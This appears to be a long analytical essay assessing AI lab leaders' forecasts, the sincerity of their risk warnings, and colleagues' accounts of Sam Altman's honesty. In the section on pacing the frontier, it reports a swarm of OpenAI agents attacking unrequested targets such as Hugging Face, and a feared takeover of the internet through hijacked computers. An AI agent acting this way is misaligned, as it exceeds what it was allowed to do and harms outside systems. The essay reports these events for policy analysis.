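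Altman does best in the table, but he also made easier forecasts. Saying that the "first" agents "may" arrive is much safer than saying that AI will be smarter than anyone alive. Even so, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned online scorecard, counts his forecast about agents as a miss. Altman had added that agents would "materially change the output of companies", and there was little sign of that by the end of 2025. Of the five forecasts the Ledger had settled by September 2026, only one was right, and Altman, Musk and Amodei each had a miss. But the Ledger deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably wilder than average.

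The research intern was more a goal than a forecast, and Altman said at the time that OpenAI might "totally fail" at it. OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had succeeded, though it had both set the goal and judged the result itself.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code has attracted the most argument. He made it on 10 March 2025, and added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code, though programmers would still specify what they wanted. In October, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90 per cent forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

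Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined this the same month, partly through private conversations with Anthropic employees. The verdict depends on what one counts:

- For code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, the AI share was probably nearer 50 per cent, although some teams were around 90.
- With throwaway scripts and anything else useful included, it was probably closer to 90 than to 50.
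- For professional programming everywhere, which is a natural reading of "the code", the forecast looks considerably worse.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list, calls the forecast false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that lines of code are the wrong thing to count. Redwood Research similarly argues that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, so engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI writes 90 per cent of the code. Amodei complained that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90 per cent of its engineers, which he had never predicted.

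The forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months was right about the direction but too early. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic.

Two press accounts of Amodei's forecast at Davos dropped the word "might", and with it much of the uncertainty. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* quotes him as saying "We might be 6 to 12 months away". Kahn reported this as models replacing the work of all software developers within a year, and Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout*, described engineers becoming "obsolete".

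Webmatrices also argues that Amodei simply reset the old deadline. That seems unfair, because doing the whole job is a harder test than writing the code. The new forecast doesn't look likely to come true by January, though. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, gives a September figure that suggests people were still leading most of the company's research and development.

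### Nobel-level models

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" matters more than the one about code because the company's case for urgency depends on it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the forecast testable. Anthropic described models that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and complete tasks lasting days or weeks on their own. Such models should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, so the forecast has failed if they clearly can't by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

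It is also unclear how confident Anthropic was. Its statements range from "we expect" to "could", and in the same month Amodei's own estimate was two to four years, a range that starts at about the time the company's official window ends. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of an AI system that could design its own successor, "We are not there yet" (*When AI builds itself*).

The sceptics also underestimated the pace of progress. Redwood Research relied on a trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The trend implied that models would complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability, by the end of 2026, but they did so in April. This doesn't make Anthropic's date right, but correcting the sceptics' forecast brings it closer to Anthropic's.

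### Why hardly any of these forecasts can be scored

"Right" and "wrong" are crude grades, because someone who said 60 per cent should lose less by being wrong than someone who said 90. The Brier score does this. For $n$ forecasts, where $f_i$ is the probability given to an event and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast that fails scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and a 60 per cent forecast that fails scores 0.36. Always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many questions would have done better to say 50 per cent every time.

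Exaggeration also worsens the score. Suppose a lab head thinks something is 60 per cent likely. An honest forecast has an expected score of $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. Saying 90 per cent to impress investors raises it to $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.33$.

A Brier score requires a probability, a deadline and an outcome that people can agree on. None of the settled forecasts in the table came with a numerical probability, so none of the lab heads has a Brier score from it. Redwood Research guessed that "three to six months" meant about a 65 per cent chance within six months, which would give Amodei a score of 0.42 for the forecast about code. But Amodei never said 65 per cent, so he could reasonably object to a score based on it.

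Other statements lack a usable deadline. Liang said in 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away, and Sutskever said in 2025 that a system that can learn like a person was five to twenty years away. In his 2018 email, Musk gave OpenAI a zero per cent chance of being relevant compared with Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI seven months later, which was arguably such a change, so his forecast can't be scored either.

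Hassabis and Amodei have come closest to making forecasts that can be scored. Hassabis gave his forecast a 50 per cent probability, but his definition of AGI, as Kahn reports it, includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, which will be hard to judge. He also said AGI was "five to 10 years" away. Counted from Davos, that range begins in 2031, just after the deadline for his 50 per cent forecast. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident about Nobel-level models. If we take his confidence as 75 per cent, his Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong, while Hassabis will get 0.25 either way.

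Even then, we could conclude very little from one forecast each. In a 2023 review of AI forecasts, Open Philanthropy mentions an earlier analysis of 64 resolved questions that found only weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. A handful of questions is too few to rank Amodei against Hassabis, since 64 were too few to establish whether a whole crowd of forecasters was biased.

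### How company leaders compare with other forecasters

Comparing groups of forecasters is easier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd writes that you would have done pretty well by assuming that what they predicted in six months would take six to 18.

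Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard maths questions, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, his own estimate of a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027 has a Brier score of 0.86. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

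Earlier forecasts had also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Gizmodo reports that in 2022, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

Outsiders could do well if they took the possibility of fast progress seriously. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, AI 2027, which many had considered extreme. They found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, something they expected in a year would take 16 months. Todd puts the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

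Todd's findings are good evidence against dismissing everything lab heads say about AI as hype. They are weaker evidence of good judgement, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will look wise when progress is fast. Progress was fast during the 18 months Todd covered, and he says his own early forecasts were too slow because he wasn't sure that a recent speed-up would last. An average for company leaders also hides a lot of variation. Musk and Hassabis have given very different dates for AGI, so they can't both be only slightly too optimistic.

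### Inside knowledge and self-fulfilling forecasts

Lab heads have an advantage over the forecasters Todd compared them with, because they see models months before the public does. Their forecasts about the next half-year may partly describe models their labs are already running. This makes Amodei's miss on code more surprising, since he was in a better position than almost anyone to know how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing, and his forecast was still much too early.

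Lab heads can also help make their forecasts come true. A chief executive who has promised that AI will write 90 per cent of the code can encourage engineers to use it for everything, and Redwood Research notes that this raises AI's share of the code without raising output by nearly as much. On a larger scale, forecasts of rapid progress attract investment, which buys chips that produce some of that progress. OpenAI's belief in scaling worked this way, though the investment would not have helped if larger models had stopped improving.

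Because of these advantages, a lab head's long-range forecasts about the whole field are a better test of technical judgement than short-range forecasts about their own company. The short-range forecasts are a better test of candour, since the lab head has facts that outsiders mostly lack. Redwood Research was more worried by Amodei's "absolutely true" than by the original miss, and suggested giving little weight to his off-the-cuff remarks. It did trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, because those claims go through more checks.

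Outside evaluators can help, if the lab lets them publish what they find. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate that Anthropic commissioned from METR of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved about twice as fast in the past year as before, and METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. That would be some of the best evidence yet for Amodei's view of where the technology is going. But METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind the estimate, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was then about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

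## Whether the warnings about AI are sincere

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk have all warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, and all four are still building it. Some observers think they are frightened, and others think the warnings are marketing. Sincere warnings would be some evidence of benevolence, while insincere ones would be strong evidence against integrity.

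Alexander describes how cynics explain the warnings. Some say they are hype, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of doing office work. Others say they distract the press from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders persuade the government to write rules that keep competitors out. All of these explanations give lab heads a commercial reason to warn, so it helps to look at what they said before they had an AI company to promote.

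### Early warnings, 2013 to 2017

In October 2013, Amodei, then a biophysics post-doc at Stanford, joined a long conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of superhuman AI. MIRI (2014) published a summary. Amodei took the subject seriously, but he spent much of the conversation arguing that MIRI was too worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, until it becomes powerful enough to cover the world in smiley faces instead. Amodei found that sort of failure implausible.

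In the 62-page transcript, which MIRI also released, he suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works, so "we aren't threatened in the first place". He did think it dangerous for an AI to plan around how people would respond to what it told them, but expected designers to find ways to reduce the risk.

Altman sounded far more alarmed two years later, when he was running Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it could kill us without being evil, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints the second part, in which he asked governments to regulate the technology. He wanted companies to show regulators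 what their systems could do, outsiders to review parts of the code, and a person to approve each round of self-improvement. He also wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He co-founded OpenAI later that year.

By July 2017, Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI, then still a non-profit. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) asked him why anyone should worry. Amodei saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and thought people should take this seriously as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. He rejected MIRI's view that this was the default outcome. He compared safety work to installing a fire alarm, and said he had no interest in getting rich from AGI and wasn't trying to slow progress.

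### From the extinction statement to pacing

In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who by then all ran leading labs, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other technology executives took different positions, as Pillay recounts. Nadella said in mid-2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, even if it arrived fast. Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that the best way to stop AI getting out of control was to distribute it widely. Microsoft and Meta have raised and spent enormous sums without predicting catastrophe, so warning people is evidently not the only commercial strategy.

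The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In January, Amodei published a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning of civilisation-level damage. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

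On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

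- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

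Several news reports called this a pause, but Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting". He said he hadn't supported slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

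Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other big American labs responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. If $L$ is the loss from the scaling-laws paper,

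$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs could limit capability by agreeing not to go below a set perplexity.

A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their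 understanding.

Perplexity would be an imperfect measure for such limits. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model's loss does not always reflect its usefulness. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within an agreed perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system.

### Alexander's case for sincerity

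Alexander thinks the cynical stories are clearly false, and begins with experts outside the big labs. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both now campaign about the danger. (LeCun, who runs an AI company, isn't worried.)

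This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that any particular lab head is sincere, since a cynic could repeat a fear that other people really have.

Alexander also argues that lab heads gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. That is about right for Altman but generous to Amodei, who was arguing against alarm in 2013 and wasn't trying to slow anything down in 2017. Amodei's warnings grew along with his company, which a cynic could take as a sign of insincerity. But AI also became much more capable over those years, so a sincere person would probably have become more worried too.

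Amodei's proposed remedy is better evidence of his sincerity, because it has hardly changed. In 2017 he was already worried about an arms race and hoped that labs could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account in which Hedley suggested to executives that a coalition of labs might eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei's 2026 plan is much the same, and in 2017 he had no company of his own that such a plan could protect.

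Finally, Alexander argues that these corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". The argument has some merit, because telling legislators that your product may kill everyone invites them to ban it. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Still, the warnings don't seem to have put investors off. Three days after Amodei's essay, Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic might file to go public that week, seeking $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion.

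### Regulatory capture, and warnings that pay

David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, has repeatedly called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

How much a limit on AI development protects the leading lab depends on the kind of limit. If every lab may improve only at a certain rate, a lab that is a year behind stays behind. If there is instead a ceiling on capability, as Altman and Brockman proposed, the labs below it can catch up while the leaders wait. A leader that only wanted to protect its lead would therefore have little reason to want a ceiling.

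The cost of complying with the rules is probably a bigger worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans for regulation that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published before the September essay. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the aviation regulator can ground a plane. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. If certification cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on certification, but most start-ups would go bankrupt. All three plans target only the most powerful models, which protects small companies unless they try to reach the frontier.

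OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit the regulatory capture theory very well. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

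A company that wanted expensive rules to drive out smaller competitors would presumably support the audits. Opposing them looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation, and is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2015 request for outside code reviews. He might reply that he wants national and international rules rather than a different set in each state.

Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere, but that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Quartz similarly suggested that Amodei's January essay was partly a "positioning statement". People often find it easy to believe in policies that benefit them. If Baker is right, the public would still need to ask whether the proposed rules were good for anyone else, even if Alexander showed that the warnings were sincere.

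### How much a warning should change your mind

Baker's point also affects how much we can learn from a warning. Let $S$ mean that a lab head sincerely believes AI could be catastrophic, and $W$ that the lab head warns about it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of sincerity after hearing the warning:

$$P(S \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(W \mid S)\,P(S) + P(W \mid \text{not-}S)\,P(\text{not-}S)}$$

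We assume even odds that a lab head is sincere, and a 0.8 chance that a sincere person would warn about AI before owning a lab. Someone who warns only for strategic reasons has little to gain that early, so we assume a 0.1 chance for them. The probability that a lab head who gave an early warning is sincere is then $0.4/(0.4+0.05)$, or 89 per cent.

Now suppose the same person warns for the first time in 2026, when warnings attract attention and may shape regulation. The chance that a sincere person would warn is still 0.8, but the chance that a strategic person would has risen to, say, 0.6. The probability of sincerity is then $0.4/(0.4+0.3)$, or 57 per cent. The numbers are made up, but the example shows why the 2013, 2015 and 2017 records are better evidence of sincerity than the much louder statements of 2026.

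The result depends heavily on the assumed chance that a strategic person would have warned about AI. For Altman, 0.1 may be too low, because he helped found an AI lab in the same year as his posts and may already have been thinking about it when he wrote them. Raising the figure to 0.3 lowers the probability that he was sincere from 89 per cent to 73. People can also change once they have more to lose. If one in four sincere early warners has since stopped believing in the danger, the original 89 per cent falls to 67. Repeating the warning today restores little confidence, since anyone who had warned in 2015 would look inconsistent if they stopped.

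This test doesn't favour researchers over business people. Altman's early warning was starker than anything Amodei said in 2013 or 2017, and Musk was comparing AI to summoning a demon in 2014. Altman and Amodei also didn't develop their views separately. Altman's posts end by thanking several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". Amodei may be right that scientists feel more responsible for their technology, but who warned first isn't evidence for it.

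### Looking for costly signals

Talking about danger requires little sacrifice. A costly signal is informative because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires. In the Bayesian example, the chance that the strategic person would do such an act is close to zero.

The clearest cases of sincere warnings come from employees who left. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Their willingness to give up this money is strong evidence that some people inside the labs believe the warnings. But neither ran a lab, and Coxon's warning was partly about the people who do. Amodei also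 left OpenAI over his concerns, which was risky at the time, but founding Anthropic turned out to be extremely profitable.

Altman told *Fortune* in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision disappointed investors who had hoped for a huge flotation, and it may be a sign that his warnings are sincere. However, companies also delay flotations for ordinary financial reasons, and Altman postponed the proceeds without giving them up.

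OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. The pause probably set the company back somewhat, but its agents had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, so it would have had good reasons to pause even if its head cared only about avoiding lawsuits.

Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is better designed as a signal of sincerity, because it is riskier for a dishonest lab than for an honest one. Any lab that admits evaluators loses some privacy, but one that breaks its own safety rules also risks being reported. The promise's value depends on whether Anthropic keeps it and on what it lets the evaluators publish.

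The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed, on the other hand, cost OpenAI nothing until other labs agree to them.

### Why a sincere lab head might still race

The night Amodei published his essay, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposals were just another attempt at regulatory capture, or an election-season trick. But a lab head could be sincere and still not slow down voluntarily.

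Suppose a sincere lab head scores the outcome 10 if both leading labs slow down, 6 if only the other lab slows, 3 if both race, and 0 if only their own lab slows and a reckless competitor wins. If the other lab will slow with probability $q$, slowing has an expected score of $10q$ and racing has an expected score of $6q + 3(1-q)$. Slowing is better only if $q$ is above $3/7$, or about 43 per cent. Below that, the sincere lab head races, even though they would prefer that both labs slow.

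A cynical lab head might assign a payoff of 12 to racing while the other lab slows, and would then race whatever the value of $q$. Outsiders who see a lab racing therefore can't tell whether its head is cynical or sincere. They could learn more by offering both labs an agreement that each can verify, because only the cynic would want to refuse.

Real lab heads do reason this way. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, notes that Amodei's limits depend on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. As he did at Davos, Amodei also pointed to foreign competitors, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. This position is coherent, but someone confident that the other side won't stop can also use it to excuse almost any amount of racing.

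Umoh compares the lab heads' dilemma with that of worried employees, who can leave and speak freely or stay and try to change the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. Coxon and Hubinger both seem sincere, so sincerity alone doesn't determine whether someone keeps helping to build the technology.

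Amodei's embedded evaluators could raise $q$ by letting each lab check that the others had slowed down, but the labs would have to trust the evaluators. Amodei gives METR as an example of a suitable organisation. Olson reports that sceptics in the industry object to METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. If OpenAI or xAI suspected METR of favouring Anthropic, its reports would do little to persuade them that slowing down was safe.

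## What colleagues have said about honesty

Outsiders usually can't check what a lab head says about unreleased models, so they have to decide whether to believe it. This is the main reason to care more about honesty than credentials. An excellent research record is little help if the lab head misdescribes the research. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus argues that people should not trust Altman and that outsiders should review his decisions. He asks whether readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack.

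Sutskever doubts that many candidates would meet a high standard of honesty. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he predicts that whoever controls AGI will probably be very good at gaining and using power. He thinks it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, and compares deciding who should have it to "choosing between different politicians". If he is right, it is more useful to compare the lab heads' honesty with one another's.

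Colleagues are well placed to judge a lab head's honesty, because they can compare what they were told with what happened. But they may have grudges, shares or rival companies. Colleagues have said much more about Altman's honesty than about any other lab head's.

### The 2017 email

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money than a non-profit. Altman and Musk both wanted to be chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent them an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which OpenAI (2024) published.

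They told Altman that whenever they were stuck, he had found an answer that proved "deep and correct". But they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. His stated reasons for wanting the title had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

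They also criticised themselves, writing that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from objecting earlier and that they "did not speak our full truth". Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

The email is good evidence that two close colleagues had doubts about Altman six years before the board dismissed him, though it doesn't accuse him of lying. They wrote to him directly and hoped to go on working with him. OpenAI published the email as evidence against Musk, so nobody chose it to make Altman look bad.

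### Sutskever's memos

By November 2023, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He then talked to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He began the memo he sent them by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another.

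Reported lengths of Sutskever's dossier differ because some cover only the memo about Altman, which ran to 52 pages, while gentic.news puts the whole dossier at roughly 70. The other 18 or so pages are probably a separate memo criticising Brockman, which Sutskever also sent to the board.

Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send the memo to Altman, who he thought would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

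Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he conceded that much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Two of the claims show the problem:

- The memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it. Altman maintains that Y Combinator did not fire him.
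- The memo said that Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. Sutskever did not speak to the colleague. He testified that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but realised in hindsight that he did not.

Sutskever said he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo because it "didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but no facts that changed his view. At least one complaint was first-hand. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That could be lying, but a manager who avoids arguments or keeps changing his mind might do the same.

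### The dismissal and the return

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it but giving no details (Fortune, 2023). Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman lost the chairmanship and then quit.

Toner later testified that there had been no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

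On Sunday night, Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return, and dozens announced they were quitting, The Information reported. Microsoft said it had hired Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman come back, according to Good Morning America. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

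Some of the people who wanted Altman back did not trust him, so the letter was less of a vote of confidence than it looks. Sutskever signed it days after sending his memo, and later said he was trying to save the company from destruction. Murati also wanted Altman to stay, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sarkari Forms reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

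Most of the staff had not seen the memos either, and many had shares that would have lost value if the company collapsed. The letter is strong evidence that employees thought OpenAI needed Altman, which is mostly a judgement about his ability.

### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry out an outside review and oversaw it, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

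WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It also found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

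Directors can be free to keep a chief executive who has been less than candid, so this doesn't clear Altman, though people sometimes describe it that way. The summary establishes that the old directors sincerely distrusted him, but not whether what he had told them was true, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

The full findings might answer that, but it is unclear whether they were ever written down. According to OODA Loop, the lawyers submitted a report that OpenAI chose not to publish. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, writes that the review never produced a written report. OpenAI's summary mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times, which fits Tech Brew's account better.

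### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. They spoke to Altman more than a dozen times and to more than 100 people close to him. Their evidence included Sutskever's memos and over 200 pages of notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

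One complaint in Amodei's notes concerns a clause he had argued for in OpenAI's charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with another lab that was closer to building AGI safely and help it instead. Preserving this clause was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto any such merger. He concluded in the notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

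In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz say that most of their sources described many small episodes that made it hard to rely on what Altman said, and that they found no "smoking gun". In one of the trivial episodes, colleagues recalled that he claimed to be a champion table-tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. The serious episodes included allegations that he had concealed financial interests and misled executives and directors about safety testing.

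Farrow's explanation is that Altman often "wants what you want in this moment". Altman described himself as a people pleaser who is averse to conflict, and said that some of his positions had changed because circumstances had. Farrow found this partly convincing. He did not conclude that Altman was a villain, and believes that Altman often means what he says when he says it. That would make Altman less blameworthy but his statements no more reliable.

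The lack of a smoking gun makes the evidence hard to weigh. Anyone who spent a year collecting screenshots about a busy executive could probably fill 52 pages. Farrow also found that Altman's rivals were circulating damaging claims that did not stand up, some of them through intermediaries whom Musk paid. (Musk declined an interview, though some of his intermediaries responded to the magazine's fact-checkers.)

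The more credible complaints are similar and come from different years, which is better evidence than the number of pages. Brockman and Sutskever wrote about Altman's changing reasons in 2017, Amodei left with his notes in 2020, and Murati and the board had their own disputes with him by 2023.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken an agreement to keep OpenAI a non-profit and had enriched themselves. The case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made Altman's honesty central to the case, though it was not one of the legal claims. Molo told the jury that if they did not believe Altman, OpenAI could not win.

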